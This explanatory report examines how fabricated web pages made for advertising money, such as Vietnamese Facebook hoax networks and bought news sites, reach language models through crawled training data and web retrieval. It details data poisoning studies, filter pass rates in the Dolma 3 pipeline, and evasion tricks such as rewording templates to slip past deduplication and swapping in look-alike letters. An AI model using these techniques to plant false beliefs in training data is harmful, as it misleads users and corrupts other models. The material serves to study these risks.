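# Fabricated web pages made for advertising money and their effect on what AI models believe

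## How a page made for advertising money reaches a model

A content farm is a website that publishes large volumes of cheap articles, now often machine-written, to earn advertising money from visits. Some of these sites carry fabricated pages, which present invented claims about real people and events as fact. Their operators want human readers, but the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini learn from text that developers collect across the web, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. A story written for clicks can therefore change what a chatbot tells someone who never saw the page. This effect is called collateral corruption when false text introduces errors into a model's answers and its author did not seek that result.

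The evidence for this is uneven. Journalists and auditors have caught chatbots repeating false pages, and researchers have trained small models on false text and measured the change. Connecting these findings takes a good deal of inference, because nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without one particular web page and compare the results.

### The advertising money

A site owner can sell ad space without finding advertisers by joining an advertising platform, which automatically picks an ad each time somebody opens the page. Google's platform, AdSense, used to pay sites mainly when a visitor clicked an ad. In 2023, Google announced a move to payment per impression, meaning each time an ad is shown (Taylor, 2023, *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*). Under this system, a site earns money even if the visitor neither clicks the ad nor believes the article.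 When Google's own buying service places the ad, that service keeps about 15 cents of each dollar the advertiser spends, and the site gets 80 percent of the rest, or about 68 cents.

Advertisers often do not know where their ads appear. In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024) found that 74.5 percent of 1,276 websites that publish misinformation earned advertising money between 2019 and 2021. They also tracked the hundred most active advertisers week by week. In a given week, 79.8 percent of those using automated platforms had ads on such a site, compared with 7.74 percent of those not using them. These figures are now dated. In Europe, Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* reports Google display ads on 48.1 percent of low-credibility websites and 79.2 percent of high-credibility ones. The sums can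 look small to advertisers. In a benchmark by ANA (2025), the American advertisers' trade association, sites made purely for advertising received 0.39 percent of participants' spending.

These pages cost so little to make that a few readers can pay for one. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, examined a network of more than 200 sites whose operators had left their prompts, the instructions to the text and image generators, exposed in the pages' code. The three work for DoubleVerify, which sells protection against such sites. Pictures cost four cents a slide and articles ran to as many as 56 slides, so a page cost less than 2.25 dollars. Each slide could hold eight banners, so a reader who clicked through all 56 would see 448 ads. At one dollar per thousand impressions, those ads would earn the site about 45 cents, and five such readers would pay for the page.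 The one-dollar rate is a guess and is meant to be low. Advertisers in a later benchmark by ANA (2026) paid averages of 6.55 to 7.90 dollars, though those prices include television streaming and a content farm's space presumably sells for less.

That network's pages were mostly lists and quizzes, including health scares. An invented story about a celebrity costs no more to generate and already has an audience. Newsday (2025), in a report on death hoaxes about the actor Jackie Chan, explained that bigger stars may attract more clicks. Indicator reported that one false rumour about Vanessa Bryant, the widow of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, drew over 36 million views in four days on Facebook, with a link in the comments to a related article. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) documents a network, run largely from Vietnam, that reuses one template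 for different public figures. Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist who has written a history of online fakes, told Newsday that most hoaxers probably earn no more than a few thousand dollars, which is decent money in some countries.

Much of the traffic comes from social media, but search engines matter too. Chen, Romero and Heung, in *‘Industrial’ clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics*, traced invented stories about Australian politicians, including one that Senator Pauline Hanson had launched a $12 million lawsuit against the governing party. An analyst they interviewed thought the websites were built for search algorithms to pick up. Operators also buy web addresses whose registration has lapsed, which gives them a legitimate site's history and traffic. One address in the DoubleVerify network had a connection to a financial blogger who had died, according to Axios' *Fraudsters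 create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). A page that ranks well in search to attract people is also well placed to be found by a chatbot that searches the web.

### Training and retrieval

The training route starts with a crawl, in which a program visits web addresses and stores what it finds. It collects a fabricated page in the same way as any other new page. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has operated since 2007, keeps a public archive of its crawls, and many pretraining corpora (the bodies of text on which developers first train a language model) draw on it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are among the companies that have trained models on the archive, according to an investigation by The Atlantic that PPC Land summarised. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages collected in about two weeks, including 479 million at addresses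 that no earlier crawl had visited.

Text extraction then strips out code, pictures and layout. In the June archive, the raw page captures take up 82.68 tebibytes compressed, and the extracted text takes up 5.69. Extraction also removes the ad banners, which were the clearest sign of the page's purpose. Developers then remove duplicates and drop pages that score badly with a quality classifier, a small model trained to grade pages.

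The remaining text goes into pretraining. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. A sentence about a lawsuit that nobody filed changes the weights just as a true one would. Later, the developers tune the model on sample conversations and on judgements of its answers. Tuning greatly changes the model's manner, but it does not reliably remove what the model learned in pretraining. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) cites earlier work in which some effects of false pretraining text survived tuning.

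Retrieval supplies web pages to a trained model without changing its weights. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search query, and a search engine ranks the matching pages. The chatbot then adds the text of a few of them to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer based on that input. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above ordinary search results, works this way. It once gave a false account of the funeral of Jackie Bezos, the mother of Amazon's founder. A single fabricated page can be enough to produce a false answer if it ranks high and the other retrieved pages don't contradict it.

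The two routes differ in how long a false claim lasts. With retrieval a page can take effect as soon as a search engine lists it, and its influence ends when it drops out of the results. Figures for the usual interval are hard to find, and the claim can outlive the page anyway. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes chatbots that had stopped citing one network of Russian propaganda sites and went on repeating its stories from other unreliable sources. (Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and audits chatbots.)

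Through training, a page takes longer to affect a model and longer to stop affecting it. The page has no effect until a developer trains a model on a crawl that contains it, and deleting it from the web after that doesn't change the model. The copy stored in the crawl may also remain. PPC Land reported that The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles, and that The Atlantic still found many of them in the archives in 2025. Common Crawl says it has made such changes as far as is technically possible. A person who asked it to remove an invented story about them would presumably have no more success.

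A model does not simply forget a falsehood as training continues. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities, then trained them for 2,048 more steps on text that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that opened with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. In companion studies on several families of models, training on the true capitals suppressed the false answers, so contrary text seems to remove a falsehood, rather than further training alone. Exact figures are less durable and can fade while the rest of a false story stays.

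On both routes, a fabricated page does the most harm where few other pages cover the subject. Researchers at Microsoft introduced the term "data void" for a question that few reliable pages address, so that unreliable ones dominate the results. Sadeghi gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish fighter pilot who Russian state media said was killed in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Before the story spread, the name had been associated online only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, and several chatbots repeated the death as fact. By contrast, all but one of the chatbots in NewsGuard's test gave a correct account of the massacre at Bucha, which newspapers had covered in many languages.

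An invented celebrity story creates the same kind of gap in coverage as the Hansen story, which was propaganda and unrelated to advertising. Newspapers do not normally run articles about lawsuits that nobody filed, so the false pages may be the only ones on the subject until a fact-checker notices them.

### Measuring what a model believes

To say that a false page changed a model's belief, one needs a measure of belief. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, define it as a learned preference between competing answers, which implies nothing about inner experience. A researcher gives the model a question and two candidate answers, one true and one false, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of each answer. The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certainty and falls further below zero the less likely the token. Let *L* be the average of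 these logarithms over the tokens of an answer. Tian and Rizoiu then compute the preference for the false answer as

$$\frac{\exp(L_{\text{false}})}{\exp(L_{\text{true}}) + \exp(L_{\text{false}})}$$

If a true answer has an average of −2.0 and a false one has −1.5, their exponentials are about 0.135 and 0.223. Dividing 0.223 by their sum, 0.358, gives 0.62. Anything above one half means the model favours the false answer. Because a single phrasing can change the result, Tian and Rizoiu scored each capital with five different sentence openings. Only a preference that holds across such rewordings should be called a belief.

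The formula compares only two candidate answers and leaves out everything else the model might write, including a third answer or a refusal. A result of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean a 62 percent chance that the model will state the falsehood. The result depends only on the gap between the two averages, so −7.0 and −6.5 also give 0.62, even though both answers are then very unlikely.

Averaging over tokens creates a second difference. Suppose the true answer in the example is one token long and the false answer is three. The chance of producing the whole true answer is exp(−2.0), about 0.135, and the chance of producing the whole false answer is exp(−4.5), about 0.011. The formula favours the false answer even though the model is about twelve times more likely to write the true one. Churina and colleagues add the logarithms instead of averaging them. On their measure this model would count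 as holding the true belief, so scores from the two papers are not interchangeable.

Tian and Rizoiu also found this mismatch in practice. In three families of models, some responses asserted the false capital even though the true one scored higher. They found no case of the opposite. At least in models like theirs, a higher score for the true answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will state it.

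### Collateral corruption, poisoning and invention

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour. Sadeghi describes what looks like an attempt by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. By that account, the network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, more to dominate search results and influence AI models than to reach people. A content farm may publish equally false text without considering models at all.

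A model can also produce a falsehood that no page contains, which researchers call hallucination, because it generates likely continuations whether or not it has relevant information. Hallucination can be hard to distinguish from an error copied from a page. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), an essay on hallucination, opens with a Google AI Overview that presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. By the definitions above, this was collateral corruption, since the false text existed and its author was not aiming at a model. Telling the two apart requires finding the page, which is feasible when a chatbot cites its sources and very hard when the claim comes from the model's weights.

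Poisoning and collateral corruption differ in motive, but motive doesn't affect training, because the model gets the same tokens whether a propagandist, a researcher or a clickbait operator wrote them. Experiments that plant false text on purpose are therefore also evidence about accidental harm, although their results carry over imperfectly. They make up most of the evidence about the training route.

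The most obvious problem is dose, the share of the training text that is false. Churina and colleagues trained models on text that consisted only of true and false versions of their test facts. The models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9 percent of cases when a tenth of the text was false, in 27 to 33 percent when half was, and in over 55 percent when nine tenths or more was. A fabricated story would make up a far smaller share of any web corpus. A thousand copies in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive of 2.14 billion pages would be about one page in two million. But what matters may be the share of pages that address the particular point, and by that measure an invented event can reach a dose of 100 percent with a handful of pages.

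Many experiments also use flat statements, such as one naming Berlin as the capital of France, while a fabricated page puts its claim in a story with real names and made-up quotations. Tian and Rizoiu, who also trained a model on real Facebook posts, found that a model can learn the phrasing of a false claim without the number in it, or the number without the phrasing. Results from one-line facts therefore may not predict what a model learns from an article.

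Placement also differs. Experimenters usually add the false text in a concentrated burst of extra training on a finished model, without filtering it. A fabricated page has to pass the filters and is then mixed in with billions of others, with more training still to come. An attacker can also adjust the dose, wording and placement until the attack works, while the operator of a content farm adjusts pages to get clicks. Accidental text therefore probably has a smaller effect, usually, than the poisoning experiments found, except where a data void compensates for these differences.

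## A network of invented stories about celebrities and politicians

Many invented stories about famous people reach readers through Facebook. Lavigne and colleagues started from a Canadian investigation and traced a network of 340 Facebook pages that publish such stories for audiences in Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. People in Vietnam run most of the pages. The posts send readers to websites outside Facebook, where the stories appear alongside adverts.

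The websites probably affect language models more than the Facebook posts do. Facebook blocks most crawlers, while sites that earn money from visits have a strong incentive to let search engines in. If one of these stories enters a pretraining corpus or a chatbot's search results, it will usually come from the website.

### The size of the network

Since 2025 the network has published 355,296 posts, a little over a thousand per page. On its busiest day, 4 May 2026, it published 3,919. The posts have drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each, though a few very popular posts probably account for much of the total. *Celebrity slop* (Silverman, 2025) describes a similar group of pages. One page's post claiming that the television hosts Stephen Colbert and Rachel Maddow were planning a show together drew over 200,000 interactions, about as many as 750 average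 posts in the Canadian count. Stories cost almost nothing to make, so the operators don't need to predict which ones will become popular.

The evidence that the 340 pages belong together is that their operators created and renamed them in batches, at the same times, and reused the same stories across them. Lavigne and colleagues checked 5,894 posts from the pages that cover Canadian news and found 54 percent false or unsupported. That percentage may not hold for the network's sports and celebrity pages. It also measures only Facebook posts, while a model might instead learn from the linked articles, which are often longer and have more room for invented details.

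The remaining 46 percent may make the network harder to deal with, because the decision to block a whole website is easier when everything on it is false. Chen and colleagues saw a similar mix of real news and fabrication on the pages they tracked in Australia.

Belgian and Dutch fact-checkers have since uncovered an even larger set of over 750 Facebook pages, with almost a million posts from the past two years, according to Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026). Many of the pages appear to belong to a Vietnamese company called BeeUp, whose chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, agreed to speak to the journalists on camera. The pages falsely announced the deaths of the Dutch king and the Belgian cyclist Eddy Merckx, among others. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site that contributed to the investigation, has also found at least 300 pages aimed at Americans, with stories about more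 than 500 US celebrities. It is unclear how much these networks overlap, so adding the counts together would probably include some pages twice.

This business also operates outside Vietnam. *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes a network with links to Cambodia that makes money from hostility to immigrants and Muslims. The network has more than 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites that pose as American news outlets.

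Most of the evidence about where the pages are run comes from Facebook, which shows the country of the accounts that manage a page. *The Facebook pages using AI to flood feeds with bizarre fake stories*, by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, covers 11 pages that published invented stories about British politicians. Facebook listed at least one manager in Vietnam for ten of them, sometimes alongside another in the United States or Hong Kong, but Full Fact could not confirm those locations independently. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty in Australia, where the pages gave the contact details of American hotels and casinos. The interview with BeeUp's chief executive is better evidence, but only for that company's pages.

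### How a story is made

A story usually starts from something real that people are already talking about. The operators then add a made-up quotation, statistic or dramatic scene. Duke, who edits Lead Stories, explains in *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities* that the operators typically have a text generator connect a long list of celebrities to one big controversy, which yields dozens of nearly identical articles. Lead Stories calls this material "Viet Spam".

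The killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025 became the subject of invented stories within days. By 13 September Lead Stories was checking claims that various famous people, including Dolly Parton, Elton John, a college football coach and a motorcycle racer, had called for a moment of silence for Kirk or attended the funeral. The Facebook pages that promoted the articles were aimed at fans of Elton John and of college football teams, so each group could get a version about someone they cared about.

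Some plots are also reused in different countries. Silverman found pages claiming that Colbert had adopted "abandoned" twins, and Full Fact found a story in which Nigel Farage, leader of the Reform UK party, saved abandoned baby twins. Some of the posts adapted for Britain still mention "federal funding" or donations in dollars. In the best known of them, Farage and his partner buy a failing dog shelter and rescue 47 dogs. It drew 40,000 approving reactions and comments from people who said it would win Farage votes.

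The operators' motive for publishing stories like that is more likely to be money than politics, although Full Fact said it couldn't be certain why anyone published the British posts. Lavigne and colleagues found operators using the same templates for politicians from opposing parties, which a business would have more reason to do than a political campaign. The Australian pages also began as sports fan pages, with names like "Tennis Triumph", before several of them moved to politics. Some targets have nevertheless treated the stories as political propaganda. A spokesperson for One Nation, Pauline Hanson's party, told Chen and colleagues that the Australian pages were foreign interference. The stories may affect voters whatever the operators intended.

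Duke tracked several false stories about Micky Dolenz, the last surviving member of the pop group The Monkees. Between June and October 2025, Facebook pages claimed that Dolenz had fallen at home, collapsed on stage, had an accident after visiting flood victims and been in a motorway crash in Mississippi. While he was supposedly in hospital after the third incident, Duke happened to be sitting near him in a California restaurant. Dolenz posted a video to say he was fine, but the stories continued. The post about the crash linked to vitalzen.biz, which redirected readers to the article on feji.io. Using a separate address for links presumably lets a site keep its articles online after Facebook blocks that address.

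### The Kelce quotation

In October 2025 the same invented quote was attributed to at least five people. The National Football League had chosen the Puerto Rican musician Bad Bunny to perform at the Super Bowl, and some Americans objected. Posts then falsely quoted Jason Kelce, a retired player, as replying that if Bad Bunny was a bad fit for the event, perhaps the people complaining were a bad fit for America's future.

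Thompson, in *Jason Kelce Did NOT Say 'If Bad Bunny Is A Bad Fit...'*, found the earliest copy of the quotation in a post on X from 12 October. The next day, a Facebook page called NFL Talk published it with an image of an apparent X post in which another player, Deebo Samuel, praised the Kelce brothers for it. Thompson searched Samuel's account and found no such post. On 14 October, Kelce wrote on X that several accounts were posting false quotes in his name, and that nothing was real unless it came from one of his own platforms. By the time Thompson wrote, Facebook posts were attributing the same words to the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the former coach Nick Saban, the former player Andre Johnson and Kelce's brother Travis.

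Thompson doesn't connect the quotation to Vietnam or to an advertising network. It may have begun as an ordinary social media fake that other pages copied because it was doing well. The pattern of reuse is the same, though, and it affects what a chatbot is likely to find. Someone who asks about Jason Kelce should get a good answer from a chatbot that searches the web, because Kelce's denial and fact-checks by Lead Stories and Snopes are online. Thompson's article mentions Saban only once, in passing, so a question about him is closer to a data void. Each new name added to a template can create another data void.

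Readers who know to look for repetition can use it to spot the fakes. Duke recommends searching for a quotation, or part of one, to see whether the same words appear under other names. Duke's other warning signs include vague details, emotional stock phrases and a lack of other coverage of what would be major news. These signs are useful to a reader who has time to check, but a chatbot may not treat the lack of other coverage as suspicious.

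Look-alike letters can defeat the search that Duke recommends. The Cyrillic *а* and the Latin *a* look the same, but a computer stores them as different characters. If an author swaps a few of them, people can still read the sentence, but a search for the exact words misses it. The swap would also change how software splits a word into tokens, so a model in training would get an unusual spelling of a familiar name. Spammers have long used this trick, but Duke's list of warning signs does not include it, and figures on how many celebrity stories use it are hard to find.

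### Who pays and what the platforms have done

Companies and public bodies both fund the Canadian part of the network through advertising. According to Lavigne and colleagues, the money passes through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges, so a government department can unknowingly help pay for false articles about its own country's politicians. Full Fact saw adverts for products such as PDF readers on the websites behind the British pages.

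Facebook's owner, Meta, also makes money from these pages. All 11 of the British pages had paid for adverts on Facebook, more than 60 in total, which reached an estimated 220,000 accounts. Many of the adverts showed a picture of Farage and asked his supporters to press a button, which would build an audience for later posts. None contained the invented stories. Meta also runs a programme that pays pages for popular content, but it didn't tell Full Fact whether any of these pages were in the programme.

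Meta has removed pages when journalists asked about them. It took down 13 in March 2026 after Chen and colleagues contacted it, and the last six of the British pages after Full Fact did. Meta told Full Fact that the accounts had broken its rules on harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour. A few dozen removals is a small number for a network of 340 pages, and pages are easy to replace. A page called "AU News Today" started publishing in February 2026 in the same style as the Australian ones.

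Duke dates the rapid growth of Viet Spam to the months after Meta dropped its American fact-checkers in early 2025. Lead Stories was one of them and lost that work, so it isn't a neutral judge of the decision. Full Fact and Agence France-Presse, the agency behind the Australian investigation, still take part in Meta's fact-checking programme outside the United States. The timing fits Duke's account, but text generators were improving and getting cheaper over the same period. Lead Stories had also been finding such networks since at least 2021.

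Removing a Facebook page cuts off the readers it was sending to a website, but the article on that website stays online, where a crawler or a search engine can still collect it. Meta's removals therefore protect Facebook users much better than they protect a language model. Vietnam's law of March 2026, which requires companies to label AI-generated content, could in principle help with the websites, but only if the operators who make money from invented death stories comply with it.

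### Brown Brothers Media

An operator can also buy a news site that people and search engines already trust. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. The company, founded by brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, bought established publications on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then filled them with machine-written articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. Former insiders said the company had dismissed a large share of its writers as it adopted generative AI. In 2025 it claimed more than 50 million monthly page views across its sites, a figure outsiders can't easily verify.

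The investigation for the technology site Futurism found plagiarism, invented material, and fake authors with false credentials. The articles cover different subjects from the Vietnamese ones, and much of the output may simply have been poor or copied. The more important difference for AI models is that most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, as Harrison Dupré and Christian report in a follow-up article, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026). Sites the company had bought, including *Space Daily* and *Silicon Canals*, often held the top places in Google News' personalised feed, with many slight variations on one story.

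A Vietnamese hoax site needs Facebook because few people would find it otherwise. A publication bought from its previous owner, like a lapsed web address, keeps its old search ranking. A developer who chooses training text partly by a site's reputation could also include the new articles, at least until someone reassesses the site. This doesn't show that a chatbot has repeated a false claim from a Brown Brothers site, but their business model looks like the easier of the two routes into an AI answer.

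Google gave the reporters only a generic comment before publication and seemed to take no lasting action until the first article was out. The company behind the invented stories had already begun deleting large amounts of content when the reporters started asking questions, and by 30 September 2026 it had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. Copies of the deleted articles may survive in earlier web crawls.

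### More advertising, and writing for AI answers

*AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that monthly ad requests to low-quality AI-written pages like these rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. The number of such sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled. The figures come from DoubleVerify, whose researchers examined the slideshow network.

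A page sends an ad request each time it has a space to fill, so 834 million requests can come from far fewer readers. At 448 ads for each complete reading, as on the slideshow pages that Nagornov and colleagues examined, fewer than two million readings would produce the September total. If every request led to an ad at the low rate of one dollar per thousand, the sites would have earned about 834,000 dollars that month. DoubleVerify presumably sees only part of the market. The count also covers all low-quality AI pages, including harmless ones, so it doesn't measure how many invented stories are online.

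"GEO" in the title stands for generative engine optimisation, which means writing pages so that chatbots and AI summaries will pick them up. It is the successor to search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank well in search results. Flynn and Fischer write that brands and publishers now compete to influence what chatbots recommend. This is evidence of a new incentive, but it is weaker evidence about the networks that invent celebrity deaths, because those networks want visits rather than recommendations.

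A site that relies on advertising earns money from a chatbot's answer only if the reader follows the link to the page, and a complete answer makes that less likely. A site that takes money to promote a product gains from the answer itself. If such a site publishes something false and a chatbot repeats it, the error is not collateral corruption, because the author wanted the model to say it. One operator could easily earn money both ways, even on the same page, and an outsider would have trouble telling which purpose a given sentence served.

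*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results, and cites work from Cornell Tech on why this is difficult to enforce at the source. The rule might not apply to a story about Micky Dolenz's car crash, because its author was probably writing for Facebook and not trying to manipulate AI answers. In that case, Google would need to remove the story under another rule.

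No one appears to have documented a chatbot repeating a story from the network that Lavigne and colleagues traced. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the investigations covered Facebook pages, the websites behind them and the money, not chatbots. An inexpensive first test would be to ask several chatbots about each of a few hundred false stories, with and without web search, and check which pages they cite. Without such a test, the network is good evidence of how much false text people publish for advertising money, but its effect on AI models remains an inference.

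## What the filters on training data remove: a test on Common Crawl

An invented story on a content farm's website can affect a model's training only if it gets through the filters that developers apply to crawled text, which discard most of the web. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, built the pretraining corpus Dolma 3 for its Olmo 3 models and released the text along with the software that selected it. It started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and trained on 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty. Most of the discarded documents were duplicates or had very little usable text, so that ratio is a poor estimate of a fabricated page's chance of getting through.

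### The stages of an open pipeline

The pipeline first extracts the readable text from each page's code. It then applies the rules and scores below, which come from the institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

| Stage | What it measures | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklists | Banned words in the web address | 0.9% |
| Length rules | Whether the text is very short or very long | 40.4% |
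| Symbol rules | Whether enough of the characters are letters or digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition rules | How much of the text repeats itself | 12.5% |
| Line rules | Lines full of digits or stock phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
| Language filter | The estimated probability that the text is English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Sentences with many capitalised words or known junk patterns | 3.7% |
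| Deduplication | Whether the same or nearly the same text occurs elsewhere | 75% of what was left |
| Quality classifier | How closely the text resembles a set of good examples | The lowest 40% in each topic |

The first seven percentages are shares of the original 252.6 billion documents. Each rule applies only to the documents that the earlier rules kept, so a different order would give different percentages.

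A 600-word story about an actor's car crash should pass the rules easily. The blocklists cover spam and adult material, and the pipeline has no list of unreliable news sites. Tabloid formatting might get a page removed, since the sentence rules drop any page where at least a fifth of the sentences look suspicious. Slideshow articles like those in the DoubleVerify network could also be too short to pass, if each slide has its own address and only a few lines of text.

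Deduplication has three passes. The first deletes exact copies, many of which exist because Common Crawl visits the same page again and again. The second looks for near-copies. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and compares the set of runs in one document, *A*, with the set in another, *B*:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the number of runs that the two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either. If the result is about 0.8 or more, the pipeline keeps only the copy with the latest crawl date. The third pass removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words), keeping at least one copy of each.

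Celebrity stories that differ only in the name could fall on either side of that threshold. For example, an imaginary article might be 600 tokens long and use a celebrity's name that is three tokens long. If the name occurs ten times and an operator replaces it with another of the same length, *J* calculated on runs of three tokens is about 0.87, and the pipeline drops one version. If the name occurs twenty times, *J* is about 0.75, and the pipeline keeps both. Rewording each version with a text generator would lower *J* further. The pipeline also splits the corpus into 32 parts and compares documents only within each part, so two versions in different parts both remain after this pass, however similar they are.

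The quality classifier scores a document by its vocabulary. The institute trained it to tell ordinary web text from good examples, which came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. A high score therefore means a page reads more like a helpful answer than most of the web does. Machine-written articles may have an advantage, since chatbots wrote many of the good examples, but I know of no measurement of this.

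The scores also determine how often a page appears in the training data. The pipeline sorts documents into 24 topics, drops the lowest-scoring 40 percent of each, and can include up to seven copies of the best. A celebrity story is ranked against other entertainment pages, not textbooks, and a false page that scores very well could appear seven times. But the institute gave science and software much more weight than their share of the web, which presumably leaves less room for celebrity news, true or false.

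Some developers add another stage, in which a language model paraphrases web pages in cleaner prose, and they train the new model on the paraphrase. This stage does not score the text.

Dolma 3's crawls end in December 2024, so it cannot contain the Kelce quotation or most of the other stories from the Facebook networks, but a corpus built today with the same software could include them.

### Quality and truth

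No stage of Dolma 3's web pipeline checks claims against evidence, and cost is one likely reason. The institute spent about $11,300 on computing for the rules and scores, or roughly four and a half cents per million documents. Looking up even one claim per document would cost far more.

Filtering for quality might still remove false pages indirectly, if pages on unreliable sites were worse written. The best direct test of this is an old one, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). It rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which learned to distinguish books, Wikipedia and selected web pages from random crawled text. The paper used this filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record on facts and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores.

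The same filter's scores did vary with subject matter. Among opinion pieces from American school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and presidential elections scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Politics and sport are also favourite subjects of the Facebook networks. Dolma 3's classifier was trained on different examples, so these numbers don't apply to it, but it also scores a page only by its words.

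More recent work on classifiers gives little reason to expect better. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes their benefit mainly to removing clearly bad text, which would not include a fluent false article. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rephrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia raised its score, in some cases enough to get it past the filter.

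*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of open English and French models, describes the filter that comes closest to checking for truth. The models' developers trained its classifier on ratings that combined several qualities, including accuracy, clarity and grammar. Such ratings could mark down a page that contradicts common knowledge, but they are much less likely to catch an invented lawsuit, because the rater, human or machine, would have to know that nobody filed it.

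Developers may also come to filter less. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggest that filtering stops mattering once a developer has enough computing power, at least in the simple training set-up tested. The paper acknowledges that models trained on unfiltered text probably learn inaccuracies in some rare cases. A false story about a person with little other coverage seems a plausible example.

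### Following added text through the filters

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study of deliberate poisoning, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much added text gets through this kind of pipeline. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found reader comments on 3.4 percent of them. They replaced comments in their own stored copies with test passages averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through Dolma 3's extraction and filters.

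Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the test passages. Of the pages that remained, 28.8 percent passed the rules, 40.4 percent of those passed the language filter, and 47.1 percent of those passed the quality classifier. Deduplication made no difference. The share that passed all the filters was therefore

$$0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 0.055$$

and the share of all crawled pages that would carry a test passage into the corpus was

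$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13 percent. As an illustration, take 10,000 crawled pages. About 340 have comments, and extraction keeps the test passage on 244 of them. The rules leave 70 pages, the language filter 28 and the quality classifier 13.

Thirteen pages in 10,000 would be about 2.8 million of the 2.14 billion pages that Common Crawl collected in August 2026. Other researchers have changed a model's behaviour with as few as 250 documents. Graf and colleagues also point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of Dolma 3's documents. That comparison with 0.13 percent is loose, because the Wikipedia figure is a share of documents kept after filtering rather than of pages crawled.

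The filters kept 7.2 percent of the pages with their original comments and 5.5 percent of the altered ones. They would have dropped most of these pages anyway, and the false passages made little difference. When Graf and colleagues had a language model reword the passages over several rounds, the pass rate did not rise significantly. One passage that got through claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The software had filed its page under education and jobs, and the page scored about 300 times the minimum for that topic.

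Graf and colleagues had a small OpenAI model paraphrase 300 documents that contained a claim that one company was better than another, and the claim survived in 65.3 percent of them. Strings of random characters, which they tested separately, survived in about 1 percent. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so it is not surprising that it also preserves false statements.

The team found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages, because the slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's code. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser and still found no text that an advertiser had written.

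### From a comment to a whole article

A fabricated article is much more likely than a comment to reach the training data. The 3.4 percent figure doesn't apply, because the false text is already on the page. Extraction should also be less likely to remove it, since the software is designed to keep the main text and discard what surrounds it. An article in English also passes the language filter, which removed about 60 percent of the pages that reached it in the comment test.

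The effect of the remaining two filters, the rules and the quality classifier, is harder to estimate. If English articles passed them only as often as the comment pages did, about 1,360 of 10,000 fabricated articles would get through (0.288 × 0.471). The true number is probably higher, because many of the comment pages were short or badly formatted.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives a better estimate for the rules. It applied an earlier version of Dolma's rules to 50 million crawled pages, and about 85 percent of the English pages with at least 200 tokens passed. If 60 percent of those also passed the quality cut, about 5,100 of the 10,000 articles would remain. Both figures are illustrations and leave out deduplication and the weighting of topics. Nobody seems to have run known fabricated articles through the pipeline, though the experiment would be fairly inexpensive.

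Look-alike letters would probably change these figures only slightly. A few Cyrillic characters in an English article should not push it below the language filter's threshold, although heavy use might. A single swapped letter would make the first pass of deduplication treat two otherwise identical pages as different, but the second pass should still catch them if they are in the same part of the corpus.

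### Effects on small models

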